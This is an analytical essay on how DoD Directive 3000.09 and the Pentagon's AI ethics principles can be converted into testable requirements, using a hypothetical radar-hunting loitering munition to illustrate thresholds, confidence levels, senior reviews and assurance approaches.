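# Turning DoD Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's AI ethics principles into testable requirements

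## What the directive and the AI principles demand

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the United States military's internal policy on weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and a later Deputy Secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved a new version in January 2023. The directive binds the armed services and the department's other offices, and it governs how the services design, test, approve and use weapons with autonomous functions. It does not ban any particular weapon, and the department can rewrite it because it is not a statute.

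Since 2023, Directive 3000.09 has also required any artificial intelligence in the weapons it covers to follow the DoD AI Ethical Principles, five short statements that the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020. Under these principles, military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

Engineers cannot test a weapon against much of this language as written. The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work "as anticipated", for "appropriate" human judgment and for failures to be kept to "acceptable levels", but it sets no number for any of them. Someone has to turn these phrases into requirements that a given weapon can meet or fail.

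### Which weapons the directive covers

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can "select and engage targets" after someone has activated it, with no more input from an operator. The definition covers a weapon whose attack a human supervisor can abort, as long as the weapon could proceed without that person. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has already selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

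Suppose an operator launches a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target, into an area 10 km by 10 km. It searches for up to 30 minutes for mobile air-defense radars and dives on one that it recognizes. The munition is autonomous because the operator has chosen a class of target and an area, but no particular radar. If the operator had first located one radar and sent the same munition to home in on it, the use would be semi-autonomous. The classification therefore depends as much on how the service intends to use the weapon as on the hardware, and a weapon with both modes counts as autonomous.

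The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, or any system that is not itself a weapon system. The last exclusion has become awkward because software now does much of the finding and ranking of targets before a weapon is launched. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, favors treating the kill chain, the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it, as itself a weapon system, which would require a new definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. The dispute does not affect the loitering munition, which is autonomous under the current wording.

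### Requirements and tests

In defense acquisition, the process by which the department develops and buys equipment, a requirement states something a system must do. The program office, the team that manages a weapon, writes it into the specification and the contract, and testers check the product against it. To be testable, a requirement needs a measure, the conditions in which it applies, a threshold (the lowest value that counts as a pass) and a way to check whether the system meets it.

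"The munition shall reliably identify radars" has none of these. A testable version might be "With civilian airport and weather radars transmitting in the box, the munition shall recognize the listed enemy radar types on at least 90% of passes, as shown by flight trials and simulation." The 90% and the other figures used for this munition are invented, but anyone who disagrees with a stated figure can dispute it, and a test team knows what to fly. The services call their most important requirements "key performance parameters", and a program that misses one may have to justify its continuation.

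Verification checks that a weapon meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. The munition could recognize all twelve radar types in its specification and still fail to meet the needs of the unit that receives it, because the enemy has since bought a thirteenth type.

Evidence on both questions comes from two phases of testing. Engineers run developmental tests during design, usually under controlled conditions, to find faults while they can still be fixed and to check whether the product matches the specification. In operational tests, typical military users operate the weapon in conditions as close to combat as the testers can manage, often against a team playing the enemy. This second phase exists because a munition may work well when its designers operate it and badly with a tired crew who have had two weeks' training. The main operational test, called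 initial operational test and evaluation, normally comes before full-scale production, and further operational testing can follow once units have the weapon.

The directive requires both phases, along with "rigorous" verification and validation, whatever acquisition route a program takes. A rapid prototyping effort must undergo the same kinds of test as a conventional program, but the directive does not specify how many trials either must run.

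### The three demands in paragraph 1.2.a

Paragraph 1.2.a opens with the directive's best-known requirement, that commanders and operators must be able "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People still dispute what this phrase means. The paragraph also requires testing, verification and validation, together with training, doctrine and tactics, to provide sufficient confidence in three things. A program may therefore base that confidence partly on how it trains operators and the rules it gives them, as well as on test results.

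The directive requires the weapon to "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". A tester cannot check this until the program has written down how it expects the weapon to behave. The program also needs to describe how the adversary might adapt. Crews of mobile radars, for example, can switch off their transmitters, drive away or set up decoys that imitate the signal. In 2023 the department added that the adversary takes "realistic and practicable countermeasures", so a program does not have to defeat every imaginable trick, but it still has to argue over which ones are practicable.

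The next demand is that the weapon complete its engagements within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended, and within other relevant constraints. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator before continuing. Of the three demands, this one is already the closest to a testable requirement, because the intended time and area are often given as numbers. For the munition, they are 30 minutes and 100 square kilometers.

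Even so, writing the requirement takes some decisions. An engagement is presumably complete on impact, not when the munition starts its dive, so if a dive takes 40 seconds, the munition must start it by 29 minutes and 20 seconds or not at all. The area limit needs a similar margin. If jamming of satellite navigation can put the munition's estimate of its own position off by as much as 500 meters, the munition must keep its estimated position at least 500 meters inside every edge of the box to be sure of staying within it. That leaves a square 9 km on a side, or 81 square kilometers, which reduces the commander's search area by 19%. Jamming may also cut the radio link, and the munition must then stop because it cannot get further human input. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) set only a time limit here, not an area limit, and it let a weapon "seek" further human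 input before continuing. The 2023 version replaces "seek" with "obtain", so an unanswered request no longer satisfies the clause.

The third demand is that weapons be "sufficiently robust to minimize the probability and consequences of failures". Its meaning depends almost entirely on the glossary.

The paragraph also sets conditions on design. Hardware and software need suitable safety features, cybersecurity and protection against tampering, and relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technologies and data sources. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A program can test some of this fairly directly, for instance by timing trained operators as they deactivate the munition's search function, but "readily understandable" still needs a threshold.

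### "Acceptable levels", with no level given

The Department of Defense defines failure as any actual or perceived loss of intended function, or an inability to perform as intended. Its listed causes include coding errors, human error, lost communications, jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. A bad result therefore still counts as a failure when the enemy caused it, as when a decoy draws a munition onto a school's rooftop antenna.

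An unintended engagement is narrower than a failure. It is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. For example, a munition that finds no target and ditches in a field has failed without causing an unintended engagement.

Whether an engagement counts as unintended depends on what someone intended, but with an autonomous weapon nobody has an intention about the particular object it hits. To score the result, a tester needs the intention written down before launch as a list of radar types, an area, a time and whatever the commander wanted left alone. Rules of engagement and commanders' intent also change between operations, so the same strike could be an unintended engagement in one campaign and accepted in another.

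The definition of failure ends with a sentence that was not in the 2012 version. It defines minimizing failure as reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging. This is sensible, because a literal duty to minimize unintended engagements would favor a munition that never attacks and so has no military use. Under the new sentence, a program has to weigh two kinds of error against each other, since a stricter recognition setting will spare more civilian radars but miss more enemy ones.

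But the directive does not state the acceptable level for any weapon or class of weapon, or give a formula for deriving one. Its closest guidance is that testing should meet a standard consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, so a weapon that could do more harm should face a harder test. The directive leaves officials to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability separately.

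### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

In 2012 the Department of Defense wrote that testing, training and doctrine "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. In 2023 it changed the wording to "will provide sufficient confidence".

No test program could have kept the older promise to "ensure" performance, because trials sample only a few of the situations a weapon may meet, and a clean record in those doesn't show how it will perform in others. Testers would have had to fail every weapon if they read "ensure" literally, or pass any weapon that had gone through the usual tests if they read it loosely. "Sufficient confidence" can be read as a retreat, since it promises something about the evidence rather than about performance. But it at least has a form that testers recognize, because they routinely report how strongly results support a claim about performance.

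The new wording makes clear that the directive leaves a second number unspecified along with the first. A program needs to know the acceptable level, which is how often the munition may attack the wrong thing, and the sufficient confidence, which is how sure the program must be that the true rate is below that level. Ten flights without a wrong attack and a thousand flights without one both give an observed rate of zero, but the thousand flights are much stronger evidence that the true rate is low.

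The department also did not make the change throughout the directive. Section 3, which covers testing, still opens with the words "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. The two passages are consistent, because the phrase introduces the purpose of the tests in Section 3, whereas it described their result in paragraph 1.2.a. But a lawyer or inspector who wanted the stricter standard could still cite Section 3.

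Other edits to the testing section bear more directly on AI. The directive now requires tests of AI-enabled weapons to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the autonomy algorithms on new input data, which the 2012 text did not. The 2012 text required a regression test after any software change, meaning a repeat of earlier tests to see whether the change had broken something. The 2023 version calls for "best-available" means and methods to check that critical safety features have not degraded. It still says testers should identify new operating states, in effect new modes of behavior, and adds that the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the department's chief operational tester, decides which of them need further tests.

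The 2023 directive omits a requirement from the 2012 version that was close to testable. The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would not select and attack new targets by themselves. A test team can check this by cutting the radio link. Under the 2023 text, however, a weapon intended to select and attack new targets by itself when communications fail would count as autonomous and fall under the rules for that class.

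### The five principles

The directive reproduces the principles in full and applies them to the design, development, deployment and use of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

*Responsible* means that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use. *Equitable* commits the department to "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". *Traceable* means that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how it was developed and how it operates, and that its methods, data sources and documentation can be audited. *Reliable* means that each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and that its safety, security and effectiveness are tested and assured within those uses throughout its life. *Governable* means that AI can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that it can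 be disengaged or deactivated if it shows unintended behavior.

Only the reliable principle mentions testing, and only within a system's defined uses. The governable principle can also be tested, because it describes abilities that a weapon either has or lacks. The munition's builders could show on a range that a stop command works and how quickly. The responsible, equitable and traceable principles mainly concern people, procedures and records, so a flight test would reveal little about them. The equitable principle, for example, requires deliberate steps to minimize bias but sets no limit on the bias that remains. A program could truthfully report that it took those steps and still field a munition that confuses one country's civilian radars with military ones.

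The same part of the directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, the department's 2022 plan for putting the principles into practice. The directive also orders senior technology officials to write "concrete, testable requirements" for both the principles and the plan.

### The two senior reviews

Autonomous weapons outside certain exempt categories need two approvals from senior Pentagon officials in addition to the ordinary acquisition process. The first comes before formal development, which starts at the Milestone B decision for major programs and after the preliminary design review for others. The second comes before fielding, when the weapon becomes available for operational use. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering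 joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. A working group of officials from across the department supports their reviews.

| Subject | What reviewers verify before formal development | What reviewers verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows for it in the planned use | A demonstration that the system, training and doctrine allow it |
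| Time and area | The design keeps engagements within intended limits, or the weapon stops or asks | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | Design and concept of use account for it | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist to establish reliability, effectiveness and suitability | Tests assess these under realistic conditions and show that reprogramming is fast enough |
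| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate and the interface is readily understandable |
| AI principles | Plans exist to ensure consistency | Deployment and use will be consistent |
| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

The first review covers mostly designs and plans, since there may be little to test yet. The second, before fielding, partly checks whether the finished weapon does what the plans promised. But it has no separate item for the limits on time and area, which are the closest the directive comes to a numerical requirement, or for the risk to non-targets. Reviewers would have to address both through the general items on testing and human judgment. The testing item requires tests to "assess" performance and reliability under realistic conditions, but it does not require the weapon to reach any particular result. Senior officials can refuse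 a weapon that did badly, but they would be using their own judgment, since the directive sets no threshold.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. The first is semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode. The second is operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target materiel. The third, added in 2023, is operator-supervised systems that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, again by targeting materiel. The fourth is systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of jamming, against materiel. The loitering munition fits none of these exemptions because it searches for targets to destroy, so it would need both approvals. A later version with substantially different algorithms, targets or operating environment would need them again if the changes took it outside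 what reviewers had approved.

Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office in charge of the 2023 update, also stressed that the review does not cover early science and technology work, Breaking Defense reported. Prototypes and field experiments can therefore be well advanced before senior officials have to review them.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need." The waiver applies to the two approvals and the review criteria. Neither the waiver nor the four exemptions apply to paragraph 1.2.a or the testing section, so a program must still establish sufficient confidence that an exempt or waived weapon will function as anticipated, but without the senior review as an outside check. The 2012 directive did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 waiver clause drops that exception, though a separate paragraph still requires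 the services to conduct legal reviews. A legislative provision summarized by the Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks AI policy, would require the department to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and explain the reasons.

Almost no public evidence shows how reviewers apply these requirements. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Breaking Defense (2023) reported that by early 2023 the department was declining to discuss specific weapons when campaigners asked about past use of the process. If reviewers have since decided what "sufficient" means for a particular munition, engineers on the next program may be able to find out through official channels, but outsiders cannot.

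### Which text is in force

The 2023 revision was partly meant to clear up misunderstanding. Lawfare reported that some leaders inside the department had seen the 2012 directive as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous weapons because the scope and purpose of its review were unclear. The revision kept the review's structure but changed the standard of proof and the meaning of minimizing failure, which both matter a good deal to anyone writing a requirement. Horowitz told reporters that the new text was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023), which is a fair description of the review but understates those two changes.

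A larger change may be coming. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. ("Department of War" has been a secondary name for the Department of Defense since September 2025.) As of early December, no updated text appears to be public, although the department could have issued a revision with little notice or kept it internal. The January 2023 version is therefore the latest one available to the public, but it is unclear whether it is still in force.

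Little has been reported about what the department intends. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June news report by NOTUS, an official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The 2023 text does not require this. It defines autonomous weapons as those that can proceed without an operator once activated, and it sets out a process for approving them. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about possible changes because he trusts the military to want weapons that work.

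The memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and for testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It never mentions the five ethical principles, though some of their content appears under other names. Controllability, which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, resembles governability, and commanders remain accountable. The principles' demand for auditable methods and data has no clear counterpart. The memorandum forbids AI that embeds "ideological bias", but that is a different problem from a sensor that misreads one country's radars.

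The memorandum's definition of robustness could matter more to testers than the missing principles. A robust system maintains its performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", whereas the reliable principle covers testing only within defined uses. If the department copied the memorandum's definition into the directive, testers would have to fly the munition in weather, terrain and radio clutter it wasn't designed to handle, and someone would have to decide how far beyond the intended conditions to test.

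Standard methods for testing national security AI were due for White House review by October 3, but they were to be published only "where appropriate", so some may stay classified. The directive is also reviewed yearly, so its text could change between the first and second senior reviews of a weapon that takes several years to develop.

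## The case for a measurable threshold behind every clause

One response to the directive's missing numbers is to supply them, clause by clause, before anyone builds the weapon. The best argument for this is that an autonomous weapon contains the numbers anyway. The example munition's software scores each signal for how closely it resembles an enemy radar, and the munition dives when the score passes a set value. Suppose that at a lenient setting it recognizes 95% of the enemy radars it passes but mistakes 5% of civilian radars for enemy ones, while at a strict setting it recognizes 88% and mistakes 0.5%. If the requirement specifies only "acceptable levels" of failure, an engineer at the contractor will choose the setting, perhaps without realizing that this is a policy decision.

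The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) makes much the same point about machine learning in general. Developers can sometimes train a model for the best average performance while holding its errors within fixed limits, but they need to know the limits, which they generally can't work out for themselves.

Testers have a similar difficulty. The directive requires them to verify that a weapon's AI is "robust according to design requirements", but if those requirements set no standard for robustness, testers have nothing to compare their results with. They could report that the munition missed 16 radars out of 100, but they could not fail it for that. Senior reviewers would then have to decide whether 84% is good enough, and they would be deciding late in an expensive program, with a service waiting for its weapon.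 If the program had written down 90% before formal development, the reviewers could still accept 84%, but everyone involved would see that they had lowered the standard.

### What official guidance already expects

Much of the department's test guidance assumes that such figures exist. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), a manual for all kinds of systems, requires a program to list its main decisions and the measures and criteria that the system must meet before each one. A companion manual on AI, the department's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), describes developers retraining a model until it meets the metrics set in the requirements process.

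In practice, requirements for autonomous behavior are often "subjective, untestable, or poorly defined", according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). Department policy calls for testers to be involved while a program is still writing its requirements, so that the key technical ones are measurable, testable and achievable, but the guidebook says testers have often played a minimal part at this stage. It says their early involvement is much more important for autonomous systems, because engineers have to design in the means of testing. For instance, if the munition doesn't record the signals it rejected, nobody can find out after a flight why it ignored a target.

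The Department of Defense's 2023 directive orders the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for all non-AI elements of these weapons. A similar order covers the AI principles. Neither order directly covers how well the AI must perform, such as how often the munition's recognition software has to be right. Only the reliable principle addresses that question, and it calls for tests of effectiveness without giving a standard.

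Some outside analysts find the principles too general to guide decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence and War*, a report for CSIS, Kuntz (2025) calls the five adjectives worthy but "far from enough", because a commander deciding whether to use an AI-enabled weapon needs to predict its effects with confidence. She wants the department to develop common tools for measuring and predicting the accuracy of algorithms. But she also says that individual programs sometimes have excellent metrics, so her report supports measurement across the department more than it supports a threshold behind each clause. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) likewise calls for rigorous methods of assuring that military AI complies with policy.

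Department of Defense policy asks for measurable *key* technical requirements, but the guidance does not require a number for everything. The department's AI guidebook says that programs will need to turn the directive's clause on human judgment into a "testable hypothesis", but it also says that metrics for the principles are not well established, and its list of the principles leaves out "equitable". Requiring a threshold behind every clause would therefore extend a familiar engineering practice into areas where the department has less experience with it.

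### The parts of a testable requirement

A complete requirement has six parts: the conditions, measure, threshold and method of checking introduced earlier, plus a function and a level of confidence. If any is missing, a program may pass without achieving the clause's purpose. The directive's limit on geographic area is a good example because it looks simple.

The function is to stay inside the commander's box. The conditions might be winds of up to 15 meters per second and jamming of satellite navigation for up to 10 minutes. If the munition's estimate of its own position drifts by 50 meters a minute during jamming, the error after 10 minutes is 500 meters, the margin assumed earlier. After 20 minutes it is a kilometer, and a margin of that size would cut the usable search area from 81 square kilometers to 64. A requirement that mentioned jamming without a duration could be read as covering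 either 10 minutes or 20.

The measure is how far the munition strays outside the box. Testers can't take this distance from the munition's own log, because a munition that has drifted out of the box may still record a position inside it. The test range has to track the munition with separate instruments.

A threshold such as "no excursion on at least 99% of flights" is testable, though less reassuring than "never", which no number of flights could demonstrate. Comparisons can look more precise than they are. The AI guidebook warns against requirements like "detects targets as well as humans", because they don't specify whether the standard is the best human or the average one, or whether it applies to peak or typical performance.

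The second number the directive leaves unspecified is the confidence level, which largely determines how many flights the program needs. The program could check the munition through flight trials, simulation, code inspection or some mixture, but the method has to suit the conditions. For example, a simulator that treats jamming as a simple loss of signal would not show how the munition responds to an enemy who transmits false positions.

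### Requirements for the example munition

The same six parts work for several other clauses. The figures in this table are hypothetical. Where a threshold is a rate, the program must show with 90% confidence that the true rate meets it.

| Clause in the directive | Function and conditions | Measure and threshold | Method of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete engagements within the intended area | Stay inside the 10 km by 10 km box in winds up to 15 meters per second, with satellite navigation jammed for up to 10 minutes | No excursion on at least 99% of flights | Flights tracked by the range's own instruments, plus simulation |
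| Complete engagements within the intended time | Hit a target or disarm within 30 minutes of entering the box, in the same winds | No impact or live warhead after 30 minutes on at least 99% of flights | Flights timed by the range, plus simulation |
| Otherwise stop or obtain operator input | Break off if position error may exceed 500 meters or too little time remains for a dive, with the radio link working or cut | Breaks off within 2 seconds in at least 99% of induced faults, and without cause on no more than 5% of normal flights | Testers jam navigation and cut the link, in flight and on a laboratory bench |
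| Allow rapid reprogramming | Add a new radar type, or correct a mistaken identification, using 200 recorded signals | Updated software on the unit's munitions within 72 hours, with at least 90% recognition of the new or corrected type | Timed exercise with signals that the developers have not seen |
| Keep critical safety features after software changes | Preserve the area limit, time limit, stop command and rejection of listed civilian radars | Each feature meets its original threshold and scores no more than 0.5 percentage points below the version that reviewers approved | The same 20,000 simulated cases after every change, plus flights for new modes of behavior |

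Someone working from the AI guidebook's summary of the directive could miss the area row altogether, because the summary mentions only time frames.

The 30-minute limit in the table runs from entry into the box. If it ran from launch, a munition that needs 6 minutes to reach the box would have only 24 minutes to search. If the 40-second dive assumed earlier is an average and a headwind can stretch it to 55 seconds, a munition that starts its dive at 29 minutes and 20 seconds could hit 15 seconds late. The program therefore has to work back from the longest dive in the listed conditions, which makes the latest start 29 minutes and 5 seconds.

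The row on stopping has two thresholds because a munition that broke off its attack on every flight would always meet the first one. Engineers could build this function using what the AI guidebook calls runtime assurance, in which a monitor continuously checks whether the AI component is dependable and, if it isn't, switches to a less capable but more dependable alternative. For the munition, that alternative is to abandon the attack and ditch on empty ground. The guidebook advises testers to check that the monitor correctly detects when the AI is dependable and switches in time.

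Two more details need numbers. The first is the deadline for operator input. For example, the munition might break off if the operator has not answered within 10 seconds. The second is the point in the dive after which the munition cannot pull out. If that point comes 5 seconds before impact, the requirement should explicitly exclude those last 5 seconds, or every possible design will fail it.

A program can understate its reprogramming time by counting only the retraining. If engineers need 6 hours to retrain the software, 40 to retest it, 16 to get approval and 10 to load it onto the unit's munitions, the program could report 6 hours while the unit waited three days. The directive gives two reasons for speed. The testing section refers to new input data, such as recordings of a thirteenth radar type, while the section on review before fielding refers to correcting unintended behavior. Three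 days may be fine for the new radar but too long if the munition has just mistaken an airport radar for a target, unless the unit stops using the munition in the meantime.

Retesting takes more than half of those 72 hours, so a hurried program will try to shorten it. The requirement to preserve safety features guards against this, but it has to specify what counts as degraded. Suppose the stop command works in 99.8% of simulated cases in the approved version, against a threshold of 99%. An update that lowered this to 99.1% would still meet the threshold, though most people would say the feature had got worse. If the rule compared each version with the one before and allowed a loss of half a percentage point, ten updates could lower the rate by five points. The table therefore compares every update with the approved version, and it allows a half-point loss because two equally good versions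 will rarely score exactly the same.

Retraining counts as a change even when the data has not changed. The Department of Defense's AI test manual notes that the same training inputs can produce different models on different runs.

A change can also create a new path between operating states that were each safe before, and under the directive this may require a new operational test of the whole weapon. For example, an update might let the munition resume its search after breaking off a dive. If the 30-minute clock restarts with each search, the munition could then stay in the air well past its limit, even though the clock, the search and the break-off all pass their own tests.

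### Two meanings of "function as anticipated"

The demand that a weapon "function as anticipated" is harder to convert into a measurable threshold because "anticipated" is ambiguous. It can mean that the weapon performs at least as well as the department required, which makes the clause a performance floor. It can also mean that the weapon does what people predicted, good or bad.

These readings can give opposite results. For example, the floor reading might require a munition to recognize at least 90% of enemy radars, while the prediction reading might require its results to fall within 5 percentage points of the predicted rate. A munition that was predicted to recognize 40% and recognizes 41% in trials would pass the prediction test but fail the floor, because it misses most of its targets. One that was predicted to recognize 80% and recognizes 95% would clear the floor but fail the prediction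 test by being 15 points off. The prediction reading could even pass a dangerous weapon, such as one that mistakes 8% of civilian radars for targets, if its designers had predicted that rate.

A munition can fail for doing too well because an unexpectedly good result suggests that the people running the program don't understand the weapon. Perhaps the imitation radars on the test range all used the same make of transmitter, and the software learned to recognize the transmitter. Real radars would not have that transmitter, so the munition would not repeat its 95% result in combat. The AI guidebook says that testers can extend results to untested conditions only if they know whether the system made its decisions for the right reasons.

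Accurate predictions are also useful when performance is poor. If a commander knows that a munition recognizes 40% of radars, they can send five at one target and have a 92% chance that at least one recognizes it, if the munitions' errors are independent. If they wrongly expect 90%, they may send only one.

The directive's wording supports both readings. Its definition of failure includes an inability "to perform as intended or designed", which suggests a floor. The ordinary meaning of "anticipated" suggests a prediction, and the AI test manual requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when the system leaves its expected performance envelope. Kuntz wants commanders to have this kind of prediction too. A program can write a requirement for each reading.

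It could write the floor as: "In each listed condition, the munition shall recognize at least 90% of enemy radars of the listed types, with 90% confidence, as shown by flight trials and simulation."

For the prediction, it could write: "Before operational testing, the program shall record a predicted recognition rate for each listed condition. Flight trials shall show, with 90% confidence, that the true rate is within 5 percentage points of the prediction in every condition." The requirement covers every condition because an average can hide a bad prediction. If the program predicts 90% throughout and the munition achieves 99% in clear weather, 99% in rain and 72% among decoys, the average is exactly 90%, but the prediction for decoys is 18 points too high. Recording the predictions before testing prevents the program from fitting them to the results, and the 5-point tolerance rules out predictions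 as broad as "between 30% and 95%".

That requirement tests the engineers' predictions, but operators and commanders have to anticipate the weapon's behavior too. Another requirement could have 20 trained operators each predict, in 40 described situations, whether the munition will attack, ignore the object or break off. They might have to be right at least 85% of the time, with the munition attacking something they expected it to ignore in no more than 1% of cases. The 1% limit is strict because such an attack could be an unintended engagement.

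### How the listed conditions change a threshold

A threshold of 90% means little until the program lists the conditions in which it applies and how often each will occur in the tests. Suppose the munition recognizes 98% of radars that transmit continuously, 85% of those that transmit in short bursts and 40% of those that switch off as it approaches. If these make up 80%, 15% and 5% of the trials, its overall score is 93%, and it passes. If they make up 40%, 30% and 30%, the same munition scores 77% and fails.

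An average like this is particularly misleading against the adaptive adversaries the directive describes. Radar crews who learn of the weakness will switch off their radars more often, so the munition's real performance will move toward 40%. The floor above therefore applies to each condition separately.

Conditions written as simple ranges cause another problem. Engineers can set altitude, speed and weather limits for an aircraft and expect its performance to change smoothly within them, except in known cases such as flight near the speed of sound. The AI guidebook warns that many machine-learning models do not behave this way. A small change in the input can change the output suddenly, and failures can occur anywhere in the range, not only at its edges. A munition that recognizes a radar at 2 km and 4 km could fail to recognize it at 3 km.

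The guidebook therefore recommends examining average and worst-case performance separately, using testers who search for failures to find the worst cases. A program could also require that these testers, given two weeks with an approved simulator, find no combination of listed conditions in which recognition falls below 70%. The requirement should specify the time allowed because testers would find fewer failures in one afternoon.

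Twelve radar types, three transmission patterns, four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather and jamming on or off make 864 combinations. The AI test manual suggests checking which combinations in the real environment also appear in the test data. One practical rule is to test every pair of features at least once, such as each radar type in each kind of terrain. That takes at least 48 cases and could miss a failure that occurs only when three features combine.

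A struggling program might be tempted to shorten the list of test conditions. If it removes radars that switch off, the munition passes with the 90% requirement unchanged. *Test and Evaluation Master Plan (TEMP)*, guidance from DAU, the department's acquisition university, calls for testing systems at least to the limits of their expected mission, and some beyond normal operating limits. On this approach, the test conditions are based on what users need the weapon to do. A program can still have a legitimate reason to narrow them, since a munition that works only against continuously transmitting radars may be worth having. But it then has to tell commanders about the restriction, and the senior reviewers have to approve the narrower weapon.

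### Optimizing for the measure

The main objection to putting thresholds everywhere is that programs will work toward what their contracts measure and neglect the rest. The AI guidebook describes a hypothetical system that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the contractor's reward depends on detecting attacks, the training process will heavily penalize missed attacks. The model will then tend to raise more false alarms, possibly so many that troops can't use it.

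The performance floor proposed above has the same defect, because it measures only the share of enemy radars recognized. In a box with 2 enemy radars and 20 civilian ones, a munition that passed each radar once at the lenient setting described earlier would identify an average of 1.9 enemy radars and 1 civilian radar as targets, so about a third of the objects identified would be civilian. At the strict setting, the averages would be 1.76 and 0.1, or about one civilian radar in every 19 objects identified. Yet a 90% floor would reject the strict setting, which recognizes only 88% of enemy radars, and accept the lenient one.

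Supporters of thresholds can reply that a second threshold would fix this. If the munition may also mistake no more than 1% of civilian radars for targets, both settings fail, and the contractor has to find a better one in between or improve the software. The guidebook suggests that developers train several versions with different penalties for each kind of error. Before setting either threshold, officials could then see how many more civilian radars the munition would mistake for targets with each percentage point gained in recognition. The guidebook also cautions that standard scores combining the two errors will almost never match what commanders want.

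Programs can also make it harder to learn the test. The AI test manual requires an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the developers' data and that the developers never see. The set includes both familiar and new kinds of examples. This protects against a model that has in effect memorized the answers, but a contractor can still score very well on a badly chosen measure, even with hidden data.

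A more basic reply is that training a machine-learning model nearly always means optimizing some numerical measure. If the department doesn't supply one that reflects the mission, developers will use a generic one, so vague requirements do not prevent the narrow optimization that critics fear. This argument is persuasive for recognition software, but less so for qualities that nobody knows how to measure well, such as whether a crew under pressure is really exercising judgment. Money and test time will tend to go to the items that can cause the program to fail, and a second threshold helps only when someone has foreseen what the first one would lead people to neglect.

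The AI guidebook warns that setting evaluation criteria too early can interfere with machine-learning development, in which engineers learn what is achievable by building a series of models. But a program can set its figures at different times. The limits on time, area and stopping come from the commander's intentions and don't depend on how well a model learns, so the program can fix them before formal development. It could keep the recognition figures provisional while it builds prototypes.

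According to the guidebook, fuller test results will also let programs accept a shortfall against one threshold in return for better performance elsewhere, if the mission can still succeed. The danger is that a program whose munition scores 84% against a threshold of 90% will simply lower the threshold to 84%. To prevent this, the program would have to freeze its thresholds before testers use the withheld data, and record who approved any later change and why.

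## The case for a structured safety argument instead of a pass mark

A program could fix a threshold for every clause before testing and meet them all, and the munition could still do harm in a way nobody had thought to measure. An aid agency might set up a weather radar in the search area the day before an attack, or a fishing boat's radar might turn up on a truck. No list of conditions covers everything that can happen on a battlefield. Some engineers therefore want to require the program to make a convincing argument, based on many kinds of evidence, that the weapon is acceptable, and to let reviewers reject it.

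The Department of Defense's September 2025 autonomy guidebook is the main official source for this approach. Its guidance is written for test teams and is not binding on programs. It recommends assurance cases, monitors that can override the AI, testing that continues after fielding, and certification one task at a time.

### Why requirements for behavior are hard to write

In theory, a set of requirements should contain enough information for an outside company to build an acceptable system and for a test organization to design the tests. According to the autonomy guidebook, this works for hardware, power and communications but often fails for autonomous behavior, because the people writing the requirements cannot know in detail what situations the system will encounter.

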